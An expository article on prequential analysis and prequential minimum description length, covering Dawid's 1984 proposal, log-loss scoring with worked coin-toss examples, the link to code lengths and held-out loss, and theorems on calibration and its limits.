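# Prequential analysis and prequential minimum description length: origins, theory and the link to held-out performance

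## Predicting one observation at a time and adding up the losses

Prequential analysis is a statistical method for judging a forecaster, or any procedure that learns from data, by its successive forecasts. The forecaster takes the observations one at a time and forecasts each before seeing it. It then receives a penalty that depends on how well the forecast fitted, and may learn from the observation before forecasting the next. The score is the sum of the penalties, and a lower score is better.

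The word "prequential" contracts "predictive sequential". The statistician Philip Dawid proposed the approach under that name in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). In the same year, the information theorist Jorma Rissanen arrived at the same sum of losses from data compression, where the total is the number of bits it takes to send the data. This made the sum part of the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which prefers the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data. Each loss is a small test on unseen data, because the forecaster predicts each observation before seeing it. A recurring question is how well the total predicts a model's performance on future data.

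### The procedure

For observations x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the steps are:

1. Forecast the next observation from the ones already in hand.
2. Observe it.
3. Score the forecast against it.
4. Update the forecaster, if it is one that learns.
5. Move on by one observation and repeat.

A forecasting system is any rule that turns the observations so far into a forecast for the next one. In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid deliberately uses the term broadly. It covers a fully specified probability model, a family of models with parameters to estimate, a collection of models from which one always follows the best performer so far, and even a weather forecaster who issues a figure each day without a stated rule. The assessment depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes, not on the theory behind the forecasts.

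The procedure works with any loss, such as squared error when each forecast is a single number. For probability forecasts, the usual choice is the log loss, −log q, where q is the probability the forecast gave to what then happened. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, with one nat equal to about 1.44 bits. The loss is zero if the outcome had a forecast probability of 1, one bit if it had 1/2, two bits if it had 1/4, and infinite if it had 0.

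### Why log loss rewards honest probabilities

Suppose a weather forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Under a naive penalty of 1 − q, where q is the probability she gave to what happened, her expected penalty for announcing a chance r of rain is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r. She minimizes it by announcing r = 1, which she does not believe. Under log loss she does best by announcing 70%, for an expected penalty of 0.88 bits. Announcing 90% raises this to 1.10 bits, and announcing certain rain carries a 30% risk of an infinite loss.

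This is a general fact. Let P be the distribution that the outcome really follows and Q the forecast. The expected log loss splits into two parts:

expected loss of Q = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

The entropy H(P) is the expected loss from forecasting with P itself, which no forecaster can improve on. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)], is the expected extra loss from forecasting with Q when the data come from P. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. This is because the logarithm is concave, so the P-average of log(Q/P) is at most the logarithm of the P-average of Q/P, and that average is at most 1. In the weather example, exaggerating the forecast from 70% to 90% raises the expected loss by 0.22 bits, which is the KL divergence between the two forecasts.

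### Ten tosses of a coin

A coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads, tails, heads, heads, heads, heads, tails, heads, heads. A forecaster predicts each toss using Laplace's rule, which sets the chance of heads at (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record.

| Toss | Result | Forecast of heads | Probability given to the result | Loss (bits) | Total so far |
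|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | heads | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 3 | tails | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.00 | 3.58 |
| 4 | heads | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.74 | 4.32 |
| 5 | heads | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.58 | 4.91 |
| 6 | heads | 5/7 | 5/7 | 0.49 | 5.39 |
| 7 | heads | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.42 | 5.81 |
| 8 | tails | 7/9 | 2/9 | 2.17 | 7.98 |
| 9 | heads | 7/10 | 7/10 | 0.51 | 8.49 |
| 10 | heads | 8/11 | 8/11 | 0.46 | 8.95 |

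The sum of the n one-step-ahead losses is the cumulative loss L(n), also called the prequential score. Here L(10) is 8.95 bits. A forecaster who treats the coin as fair loses one bit on every toss, or 10 bits in total, so learning the bias reduced the loss by about one bit.

The best fixed coin in hindsight lands heads 80% of the time, and its cumulative loss would have been 7.22 bits. A forecaster's regret is its cumulative loss minus that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight, here 1.73 bits. Regret compares a forecaster with a family of models on the observed data, so it makes sense even when the family is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the distribution that generated the data.

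Any claim about future data needs an assumption about how the data are generated. The simplest is that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every observation comes from the same fixed distribution and none depends on the others. Under this assumption, the held-out loss R(i) is the forecaster's expected loss on a new observation after training on i observations, averaged over possible training samples. The learning curve is the plot of R(i) against i.

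If the coin lands heads with probability 0.8, Laplace's rule has R(0) = 1 bit, R(1) = 0.905, R(2) = 0.856 and R(10) = 0.773, and the curve falls towards the coin's entropy, 0.722. Each loss in the table is a single random draw whose expected value lies on this curve. The loss on toss 3 was two bits, for example, although the expected loss after two tosses is 0.856.

### Plug-in forecasters and Bayes mixtures

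Most forecasting systems in the theory start from a family of distributions with an unknown parameter θ, such as all coins with probability θ of heads, where θ is between 0 and 1. One kind, the plug-in forecaster, estimates θ from the past data and forecasts as if the estimate were true. It re-estimates θ after every observation.

The obvious estimate of θ is the maximum-likelihood one, the value that gives the past data the highest probability. For a coin, this is the observed share of heads. After two heads it gives tails a probability of zero, so the tails on toss 3 makes the cumulative loss infinite. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, therefore advise against the raw maximum-likelihood estimate for discrete data and recommend a slightly smoothed one. Laplace's rule smooths the estimate by adding one head and one tail to the counts, and another rule adds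 half of each. On the ten tosses above, the second rule's loss is 9.26 bits, a little more than that of Laplace's rule, but on ten heads in a row its loss is 2.50 bits against 3.46.

The other way is to use every value of θ. A Bayes mixture starts with a prior, a set of weights over the models that sums to one, and forecasts with the weighted average of the models' forecasts. After each observation, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities.

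For coins, the two constructions can coincide. Laplace's rule is both a plug-in forecaster with a smoothed estimate and a Bayes mixture with a uniform prior on θ from 0 to 1. Grünwald and Roos point out that this exact match occurs only for coins and many-sided dice. When measurements follow a bell curve of known width and unknown centre, a plug-in forecaster predicts a curve of that width centred at its estimate, while a Bayes mixture predicts a wider one because it averages over the centres that remain plausible. The plug-in forecaster's total loss then also depends on the order of the data. For example, if it forecasts each reading after the first with the mean of the earlier ones, the squared errors add up to 9 for the readings 0, 0, 3 but 11.25 for 3, 0, 0. A Bayes mixture of i.i.d. models gives the same total in any order.

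### The total is the log of a single probability

The cumulative log loss has a second reading, which needs no assumption about the data. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of a whole sequence is a product of one-step probabilities:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Take minus the logarithm of both sides. The right-hand side turns into a sum of log losses, so

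L(n) = −log p(x₁, …, xₙ).

Any joint distribution over sequences gives a probability forecast at each step. Conversely, any rule that gives a probability forecast after every possible past defines a joint distribution, obtained by multiplying the forecasts together. On this basis, Grünwald reinterprets probability distributions as prediction strategies in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*.

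In the coin example, the ten probabilities in the table multiply to 1/495, so the total loss is −log₂(1/495) ≈ 8.95 bits. Over ten tosses, Laplace's rule gives each possible count of heads, from 0 to 10, probability 1/11 and divides that equally among the sequences with that count. There are 45 ways to place two tails among ten tosses, so each such sequence has probability 1/(11 × 45) = 1/495. All 45 sequences therefore have the same total loss, although their losses on individual tosses differ.

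For a Bayes mixture the joint probability is the average of the probabilities that the separate models give to the whole sequence, with the prior as weights:

L(n) = −log ∫ p_θ(x₁, …, xₙ) π(θ) dθ.

With the even prior on coins the integral is ∫ θ⁸(1 − θ)² dθ, which is again 1/495. Bayesian statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood and compare models by it. The model with the highest marginal likelihood is also the one with the lowest cumulative log loss, and *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (2013) uses this equivalence to class the marginal likelihood as a special case of the prequential approach. A difference in cumulative log loss is a log likelihood ratio. Laplace's rule beat the fair coin by 1.05 bits, so it gave the ten tosses about 2.07 times the probability that the fair coin gave them, which is weak evidence that the coin is biased.

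The identity also explains why forecasters have regret. The probabilities that a forecasting system gives to all sequences of a given length must add up to 1. If each of the 1,024 sequences of ten tosses instead gets its probability under the coin that fits it best, the total is 4.66. So no forecaster can match the best coin in hindsight on every sequence, and one that does unusually well on some sequences must do worse on others.

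Regret can nevertheless stay small. A mixture gives the data at least w times the probability given by any model with prior weight w, so its total log loss exceeds that model's by at most log(1/w), however long the sequence. Take nine coins with heads-probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, each with prior weight 1/9. Their mixture's loss is never more than log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits above that of the best coin. On the ten tosses above, the mixture loses 8.80 bits, 1.58 more than the best coin. For a continuous range of coins no such fixed bound exists, and a theorem of Rissanen's describes how slowly the regret can grow.

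### The total as the length of a message

The word "bits" is meant literally. A code gives each possible message a string of 0s and 1s, called a code word. If no code word is the beginning of another, as with 0, 10 and 11, a receiver can split a run of concatenated code words without separators.

In a prefix code, a word of length ℓ uses up a share 2^(−ℓ) of all possible continuations of a binary string. The word 0 takes half of them, and 10 and 11 take a quarter each. The shares cannot overlap, so they add up to at most 1, which limits how many words can be short. This is Kraft's inequality, and any set of lengths that satisfies it belongs to some prefix code. Code lengths therefore correspond to probabilities. For any distribution, there is a prefix code that gives an outcome of probability q a word of −log₂ q bits, rounded up to a whole number, so improbable outcomes get long words.

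Because of the rounding, a code that handled the tosses one by one would use at least one bit per toss, so it could not compress the sequence. If sender and receiver code the sequence as a whole, the rounding adds less than one bit in total. The sequence in the table has probability 1/495, so it can have a 9-bit codeword, one bit shorter than writing down the ten results.

Arithmetic coding avoids having to list the 1,024 codewords. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides the current interval at each toss in proportion to the forecast probabilities. The first head keeps the lower half, the second keeps the lower two thirds of that, and the tail on toss 3 keeps the top quarter of the remainder, from 1/4 to 1/3. After ten tosses the interval has width 1/495, and the sender transmits a binary fraction that identifies it. This reaches the ideal length with a small overhead for the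 whole sequence (*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, 2026). The cumulative log loss in bits is thus the prequential code length of the data. A code for a whole family of models is universal if its regret per observation goes to zero as the data grow.

The receiver can decode because both sides run the same forecaster, having agreed beforehand on its starting state and update rule. The sender encodes toss 1 with the shared forecast, the receiver decodes it with the same forecast, and both update on the result. They then have identical forecasts for toss 2, and the process repeats through the last toss. The sender never transmits an estimate of θ.

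Sending the share of heads first, as one of eleven possible values, takes 3.46 bits, and coding the tosses with the 80% coin takes another 7.22. The total of 10.68 bits is more than the 10 bits needed to send the raw results. The code is wasteful because it reserves codewords for sequences with other numbers of heads, which the receiver can already rule out after learning that there were eight.

The saving matters more with a large model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe two parties who start from identical copies of a model and share the inputs, while only the sender has the labels. Sending the trained parameters directly might take billions of bits. Sending the labels in order, each coded with the current model, takes only the prequential code length, and the receiver can still rebuild the trained model.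 Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, stress that the receiver gets the parameters even though every bit in the message encodes a label. In their account, the regret counts the extra bits that implicitly describe the model.

### Compared with a test set and with cross-validation

The more familiar way to measure performance on unseen data is to set some of the data aside. An analyst might train on eight tosses, freeze the forecaster and average its loss over the other two, which estimates R(8) from only two observations. Cross-validation uses the data more fully by cutting it into blocks, holding out each block in turn and training on the rest. But toss 3 then helps to forecast toss 8 in one round, and toss 8 helps to forecast toss 3 in another. *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a NeurIPS tutorial, calls the result an indirect substitution bias.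 The prequential procedure forecasts each observation exactly once, using only earlier ones. Its drawback is that the total mixes losses from forecasters of every sample size, including the first ones, which have seen little or no data. For the 80% coin, the expected loss averaged over ten forecasts is 0.834 bits per toss, compared with 0.773 on the next toss for a forecaster trained on all ten. The order of the data can also matter. Donoway and colleagues observe that shuffling adds variance to the total without changing its expected value, and they advise using the same order, or an average over several, when comparing totals.

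## Dawid's proposal of 1984

Dawid's interest in judging forecasts began in a group of clinicians and statisticians that met twice a year at the Royal College of Physicians from about the early 1970s. The physician Wilfrid Card helped set up the group, and Dawid attended with other statisticians from University College London (UCL). Dawid recalls in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023) that the doctors hoped statistical decision theory would help them make the best use of limited resources, an aim they called "test reduction". When the discussion turned to probabilistic predictions, such as a 30% chance that a patient will recover, Dawid began to wonder what such numbers mean and how anyone could test them.

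His first answer was *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days that had a 30% forecast, and Dawid proved that Bayesian forecasters must expect their own forecasts to be well calibrated. He used weather forecasting as the illustration and then read the work of meteorologists, notably Alan Murphy, who had studied the scoring and calibration of probability forecasts. He thought their methods more sensible than what statisticians were doing. Working on calibration also made him think of forecasts as a sequence, which led to the prequential approach.

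During Dawid's early years at UCL, the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who attached probabilities only to things that someone can observe, lectured there. Dennis Lindley, the head of department who had invited him, liked to say that statisticians should concentrate on the Roman letters and not the Greek ones, meaning the data x and y and not the parameter θ. Forecasts of data can be checked against what happens, unlike estimates of an unknown mean. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, combines this focus on observables with Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation. He treats probability as a purely theoretical term with no physical counterpart, so a theory's probabilities can be tested only indirectly, through what the theory implies about outcomes.

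Seymour Geisser, John Aitchison and Ian Dunsmore had worked on prediction from a Bayesian standpoint before Dawid, who admired Aitchison and Dunsmore's book on the subject. Dawid went further, holding that prediction was "all you should be doing". Mervyn Stone, a UCL colleague who strongly influenced him, had presented cross-validation at a meeting of the Royal Statistical Society, where Dawid spoke in the discussion.

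In 1984 the Royal Statistical Society marked its 150th anniversary with a special issue of its journal. The issue contained sixteen reviews under the shared title "Present Position and Potential Developments", on subjects including medical statistics, sample surveys and Bayesian statistics. Dawid wrote the one on statistical theory and subtitled it "The Prequential Approach".

### What counts and what does not

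Dawid proposed judging how well a system will forecast by how well it has forecast. He later added three rules. First, the assessment uses only the forecasts and outcomes that occurred and ignores what might have happened in other circumstances. Second, it treats the forecaster as a black box. Third, the forecaster cannot see an outcome before forecasting it, as in the procedure described earlier. A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit any past record exactly, but it gets no credit for that because only its forecasts count.

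Most statisticians would accept the rule against looking at outcomes before forecasting them. The rule about staying close to the data is the contentious one. Its formal version is the weak prequential principle, under which an assessment of a forecasting system should depend only on the outcomes and the forecasts the system actually issued. The forecasts it would have issued for some other sequence are irrelevant. In finance, *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) applies the principle to risk estimates, and replaces the question of whether a model is correct with whether it has achieved its intended purpose.

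In the ten coin tosses scored earlier, Laplace's rule forecast heads with probability 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on, ending with 8/11 on the last toss. A second forecaster could have written down the same ten numbers before the first toss and read them out in order whatever the coin did. The two forecasters would have issued identical forecasts, so the principle forbids judging them differently.

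A criterion that uses the whole system can tell them apart. Before the first toss, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss, whereas the list gives 8/11 for the tenth. An assessor might compare the share of heads, 80%, with the average of these initial probabilities, which is 50% for Laplace's rule and about 69% for the list. Laplace's rule then looks much worse. Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential Probability*, give this kind of comparison as a breach of the principle. It is also a poor criterion because, if the coin's bias is 80%, the forecasts of Laplace's rule converge to 80% but its initial probabilities stay at 50% however many tosses there are.

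The intuition that the list reader was merely lucky is harder to dismiss. Anyone choosing whom to consult about toss 11 would want to know that only one of the two forecasters learns from the tosses. The principle excludes that knowledge from the assessment of the record, though anyone can still use it for other purposes. As a result, a record alone does not show how a forecaster would behave in circumstances that have not arisen.

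### A clash with significance tests

Statisticians using sampling theory, the standard framework of twentieth-century statistics, judge a model by its significance level, which is the probability, if the model were true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. This probability includes outcomes that did not happen, so it can depend on parts of the model that the observed data did not test.

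Dawid and Vovk constructed an example with two forecasters. For the first reading, both use a normal distribution centred on 0 with variance 4/3. After that, both use a variance of 1, but the halving forecaster centres its distribution on half the previous reading, while the constant forecaster always centres its distribution on 2. If every reading turns out to be 4, half the previous reading is always 2, so the two issue the same forecast at every step. Their cumulative losses are therefore equal, and the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1.

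Suppose the test statistic is some later reading, say the tenth. In the halving model, its distribution as seen from the start is normal with mean 0 and variance 4/3, so a value of 4 is 3.46 standard deviations above the mean and the significance level is 0.00027. In the constant model, the tenth reading has mean 2 and variance 1, so 4 is two standard deviations above the mean and the level is 0.023. The levels differ by a factor of about 85, although the two models could not have been told apart by their forecasts.

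A defender of the test could argue that the two models are different theories of the data, and that a run of 4s is stranger for a process that keeps pulling back towards 0, but the test does not use the run. The level of 0.00027 is right for someone who sees only the tenth reading. Someone who has also seen the ninth knows that the halving model predicted about 2, and would find a 4 equally surprising under both models.

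Whether the significance levels agree depends on the statistic. If the test instead uses the total of all n readings, then for large n both models place the observed total about 2√n standard deviations above its expected value, and the levels agree. Dawid and Vovk call the general version of this agreement the strong prequential principle. Even Ronald Fisher, a founder of sampling theory, sometimes disregarded how data arose. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that Fisher had said a table of counts from an experiment with an optional stopping rule should be analysed as if the sample size had been fixed in advance.

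### Likelihood when every model is false

The difference between two forecasters' cumulative log losses is a log likelihood ratio, which statisticians already used in two ways. In sampling theory it is the best statistic for deciding which of two distributions generated the data. In Bayesian statistics it is the logarithm of the factor by which the data change the odds in favour of one model over another. Both uses assume that one of the models being compared is true, which is rarely credible in practice.

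Dawid reads the likelihood ratio as a comparison of two forecasting records, which holds however the data were generated, so neither model has to be true. Suppose a sequence of ten tosses alternates strictly between heads and tails. A model that treats the coin as fair has a total log loss of 10 bits, and a model with an 80% chance of heads has a total log loss of 13.22 bits. Both models wrongly treat the tosses as independent, but the fair-coin model has forecast better by 3.22 bits, or a likelihood ratio of about 9.

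The number also gives no information about models outside the comparison. A forecaster who starts at 50% and then always gives a 90% chance to the opposite of the last result would lose only 2.37 bits. Concluding that the fair-coin model will keep its lead requires some assumption that the future will resemble the past.

### Wrong estimates, right forecasts

Judging a method by its forecasts instead of its parameter estimates changes what it means for the method to work. Classical theory calls an estimator consistent if it converges to the true value of the parameter as the data accumulate. In Dawid's example of equally correlated readings, estimation fails that test completely, but the forecasts are still good.

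Each reading follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and any two readings have the same correlation ρ, however far apart they are. A faulty scale would produce such data. Someone puts the same weight on it again and again, and each reading is

Xᵢ = μ + A + eᵢ.

The offset A has variance ρσ² and stays the same for the life of the scale, while the noise eᵢ has variance (1 − ρ)σ² and is new for each reading. Suppose the weight is 100 grams, the offset has a standard deviation of 6 grams across scales, and the noise has a standard deviation of 8 grams. Then μ = 100, σ² = 36 + 64 = 100 and ρ = 0.36. Suppose also that this scale reads 9 grams too heavy.

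The maximum-likelihood estimates go wrong as follows:

- The estimate of μ is the average reading, which converges to 109 and not to 100.
- The estimate of σ² is the spread of the readings around their average, which converges to 64 and not to 100.
- The estimate of ρ is 0, however many readings there are. Once the estimated mean equals the average reading, there is nothing left for an offset to explain, and the likelihood is highest if offsets do not vary at all.

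More readings do not help, because all of them come from the same scale and contain a single draw of A.

Now compare the forecasts. Someone who knew μ, σ² and ρ would forecast the next reading, after n readings with average x̄, with a bell curve that has

mean = x̄ + (1 − ρ)(μ − x̄) / (nρ + 1 − ρ),

variance = (1 − ρ)σ² + ρ(1 − ρ)σ² / (nρ + 1 − ρ).

The last term needs the factor ρ(1 − ρ), which Dawid's slides omit, to make the variance before the first reading σ². In both formulas the last term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, leaving a curve centred on x̄ with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The plug-in forecaster arrives at the same curve even though its three estimates are wrong. The table assumes the readings so far have mean 109 and variance 64, so the plug-in forecast has mean 109 and standard deviation 8.

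| Readings so far | Correct mean | Correct standard deviation | Extra expected loss of the plug-in forecast (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107.6 | 8.33 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 108.8 | 8.04 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 109.0 | 8.00 | 0.000003 |

The agreement holds only for further readings from the same scale. For the first reading from another scale of the same make, the correct forecast has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and the plug-in forecaster's expected loss is one bit higher than necessary. The true values of μ and ρ matter again in that case.

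### Prequential consistency

A forecasting system is prequentially consistent for a collection of distributions if, with probability 1, its forecasts come to agree with those of whichever distribution in the collection generates the data. The definition does not involve parameters. In the scale example, the plug-in forecaster is prequentially consistent even though all three of its parameter estimates are wrong.

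Dawid states that Bayes mixtures over a list of distributions are prequentially consistent, as are suitable plug-in systems. For mixtures, this follows from the bound derived earlier. If the data come from a distribution P with prior weight w, the mixture's total log loss exceeds P's by at most log(1/w). At each step, the mixture's expected excess loss is the KL divergence between P's forecast and the mixture's, averaged over possible pasts. These averages are never negative and sum to at most log(1/w) over the infinite sequence, so they shrink to zero.

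For the nine coins used earlier, each with weight 1/9, the sum is at most 3.17 bits, so the expected excess can be above 0.1 bit on at most 31 tosses, however long the sequence. The argument does not require independent observations. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that he was still fascinated by a related theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, under which two people who agree about which events have probability zero and update on the same data end up with the same probabilities for the future.

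A family with a continuous parameter needs more care, because no single value has positive prior probability. Dawid represents each family by one forecasting system that does about as well as any system can, which he calls prequentially efficient. Its forecasts then come to agree with the true ones, except possibly on a set of parameter values with prior probability zero.

Dawid also has a result for misspecified models, where no member of the family generated the data. The maximum-likelihood estimate gets ever closer to the value of θ whose forecasts would have been closest, in total KL divergence, to the correct ones along the observed sequence. This best value usually depends on the data. For the scale, with a family of independent bell curves as the model, the best values are a mean of about 109 and a variance of about 64. So the estimates that looked like failures converge to the values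 that forecast this scale best.

### Objections and replies

Glenn Shafer remembers recommending the 1984 paper to colleagues, who asked how it could be fundamental when most of statistics looks at observations in batches. In the conversation with Vovk and Shafer, Dawid replies that the batch is the special case. He estimates that 97% of statistics and machine learning assumes "a bag of exchangeable goodies", data whose order carries no information, and he finds this limiting because the world is full of sequences with far less regular structure. This is a good reason to want a theory of sequences, but it does not help an analyst who has a batch and must choose an order. According to the NeurIPS abstract, the method performs more reliably than cross-validation even when the data have no natural order, because no two observations are ever used to forecast each other. But the order is then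 arbitrary, and it can change a plug-in forecaster's total score.

The restriction to forecasts one step ahead is a more serious limit, as Dawid concedes. If a forecaster predicts the weather a week ahead every day, the results depend on assumptions about the process that one-step forecasts do not need. Part of the reason is that one-step probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole sequence, by the chain rule, but week-ahead probabilities do not, because the forecaster issues six more forecasts before learning how the first turned out. Dawid considers the week-ahead problem important but says "I don't know what to do with it".

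Dawid calls the prequential principle "rather vague" and closer to a meta-principle. It rules out some assessments without saying which of the remaining ones to use. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) runs into this problem. Its test rejects a hypothesis when a more flexible forecasting system has done significantly better than the hypothesis on the observed data. The test respects the principle, but the paper acknowledges that this is not enough to justify using it, since a poorly chosen forecasting system would make a poor test. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) points out another limit of judging forecasts by their record, which is that they can be well calibrated without coming from any coherent joint distribution.

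Dawid recalls that when he presented the paper "nobody else cared", and he doubts that the principle has changed what many people do, apart from Vovk and Shafer. But he thinks some statisticians had already been following it without a name for it. His example is the log-rank test, which compares survival in two groups of patients. At each death, the analyst tabulates who died and who was still at risk in each group. The tables depend on one another, because earlier deaths determine who is still at risk, yet the test combines them as if they were independent. The analyst calculates the expected count for each table from the patients at risk at that moment, which amounts to a one-step forecast.

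The deepest disagreement is about whether data have a true distribution. Dawid thinks they don't: "I think there's just data." Prequential consistency is hard to reconcile with this view, since its definition begins with a distribution that generates the data. Dawid responds by separating three settings. In classical statistics, where consistency theorems belong, the analyst believes that some member of the model is true. Under the prequential principle, the model is a tool for producing forecasts, and the evaluation does not assume that it is correct. In the third setting, the analyst makes no probability assumptions and looks for methods that do well on every possible sequence. Dawid prefers the third on philosophical grounds, and he and Ambuj Tewari have since shown that it is less restrictive than one might expect. Learning from arbitrary random processes, with no assumption of independence,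 is possible in exactly the same cases as learning against the worst possible sequence.

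## Testing a forecaster by its record

A lower cumulative log loss shows that one forecaster did better than another, but not that either was good. On the alternating tosses, for example, the fair-coin model beat the 80% model but still missed an obvious pattern. An absolute assessment tests whether the outcomes agree with a forecaster's probabilities, without comparing it to a second model.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

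Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain each evening for the next day, and a checker chooses which days to test. The checker may use any rule, provided he decides whether to include a day before he knows its weather. He could include every day, or only the days with a forecast near 30%. He then compares the share of chosen days on which it rained with the average forecast for those days.

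The theorem in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* concerns a coherent forecaster, one whose forecasts are all conditional probabilities from a single joint distribution. If the number of chosen days grows without limit, then under her distribution the gap between the two averages shrinks to zero with probability 1.

The proof starts from the difference between the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry) and the forecast. On every chosen day, the forecaster's own expected value for this difference is zero, whatever happened before. The differences are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. The average of n of them has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points after 100 days and 0.5 percentage points after 10,000.

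To cover the whole infinite sequence, Dawid divides the nth difference by n. The running total of these weighted differences has a variance of at most (1/4)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. A running total whose steps have expected value zero is a martingale, and a martingale with bounded variance converges with probability 1. A standard lemma then implies that the plain average of the differences goes to zero.

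The days need not be alike or independent, but the forecaster must learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) explain in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that without this feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if she regards them as independent.

Dawid found his own theorem troubling. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that she thinks the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding. If she is coherent, she must regard the results as tosses of a fair coin. Even if the maximum exceeds her figure on 800 of 1,000 days, she must still give it an even chance of doing so on the next. It would be incoherent for her to correct her forecasts for the poor record, sensible as that seems, because each forecast was already conditional on the whole record. Yet real forecasters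 are rarely calibrated perfectly, and no sensible one is certain of being so. Dawid concluded that a forecaster should hold her own distribution as tentatively as she would a computer forecasting system, and replace it if it fails. He conceded that this incoherent procedure is not guaranteed to give better results.

Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the article, accepted the theorem but did not share the worry. Coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with one another. A forecaster could write down a full joint distribution only by anticipating every future discovery and how she would respond to it, which no one can do. Kadane also pointed out that no finite run of days can contradict a statement about a limit. This limits the theorem's practical use, and a finite record needs its own tests.

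### Calibration on selected days

Agreement between forecasts and outcomes over the whole record is a weak requirement. Vovk's *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction* (2006) describes a forecaster who starts at 50% and then always predicts with certainty that the previous outcome will repeat. The differences between outcomes and forecasts always sum to 1/2 or −1/2. That is closer agreement than the true probabilities would give, but the forecaster's log loss becomes infinite the first time the outcome changes.

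Checking selected days can reveal failures that don't show in the overall average. On the alternating tosses, the fair-coin model's average forecast matches the share of heads, but every toss that follows a head lands tails, against a forecast of 50% for heads. Dawid's criterion, computable calibration, requires the average forecast to match the observed frequency on every infinite selection of days that a computer program could make from earlier outcomes and forecasts. One of his examples is the third day after two successive rainy days, if its forecast is below 50%. Under the forecaster's own distribution, each program's selection passes with probability 1, and since there are only countably many programs, all the selections pass together with probability 1.

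Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that if two computable forecasting systems both meet this criterion on the same sequence, the difference between their forecasts goes to zero. To see why, suppose that one system's chance of rain exceeded the other's by more than five percentage points on infinitely many days. A program that runs both systems could pick out those days. The share of rainy days among them would then have to approach both systems' average forecasts for those days, which is impossible because the averages stay at least five points apart.

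Two forecasters who pass thus end up with the same probabilities, although nobody assumed that the weather has true probabilities. Dawid suggests treating these shared values as the objective probabilities for the sequence, relative to the information that the forecasters use. A forecaster with satellite data may converge to different values from one who sees only past rain. With detailed enough information, the valid forecasts might all be 0 or 1, so Dawid sees no conflict between a deterministic world and a 30% chance of rain.

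The agreement holds only in the limit. For example, one model might treat a coin as fair while another gives toss i a heads-probability of 0.5 + 0.4/i, which is 90% on the first toss, 70% on the second and 63% on the third. The two models give probability zero to exactly the same sets of infinite sequences, so no criterion based on events of probability 1 can separate them. If the second model is right, its expected lead over the fair coin is only 0.83 bits over infinitely many tosses, and 0.53 of that comes from the first toss. Dawid thinks the ambiguity is harmless because the models' forecasts become indistinguishable.

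### Sequences that defeat every forecaster

In 1982 Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some coherent forecaster could be calibrated on every possible sequence. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved in one page that none can be. For any forecaster, the proof makes the chance of rain depend on her forecast x. If x is at most 1/2, the chance is x + 1/2, and otherwise it is 1 − x. After a forecast of 30% the chance of rain is 80%, and after a forecast of 70% it is 30%. No forecast equals the resulting chance of rain, so she is miscalibrated at every value that she uses often.

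Dawid's version needs no randomness, because it rains if and only if the forecast probability of rain is below 50%. The forecaster never gives more than half her probability to what happens, so her log loss is at least one bit a day. A second forecaster who runs a copy of the first could predict every day perfectly.

Dawid accepted the result and concluded more broadly that, although calibrated forecasts may exist for a given sequence and be essentially unique, no computable procedure can find them for every sequence. Mark Schervish showed that for some sequences no computable forecasts pass the calibration test. In defence, Dawid argued that such sequences are rare, since every computable Bayesian forecaster gives the set of them probability zero.

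In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot replies with a different measure of rarity. Two players take turns adding finite blocks to build an infinite sequence. On each of her turns, one player tries to spoil the forecaster's calibration by answering each forecast as in Dawid's example, until the average gap between outcomes and forecasts is at least 25 points, either on the days with forecasts below 50% or on the others. She can do this whatever the other player adds, so the forecaster is never calibrated in the long run. Topologists call a property typical when a player can always force it in this way. Belot concludes that Bayesian rationality requires being certain of success at a task where success is rare.

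Neither measure of rarity describes how weather arises. The spoiling sequences need outcomes that respond to the forecast, which a bank run might do but rain does not. For most forecasters, the impossibility result rules out a guarantee but gives no reason to doubt their forecasts.

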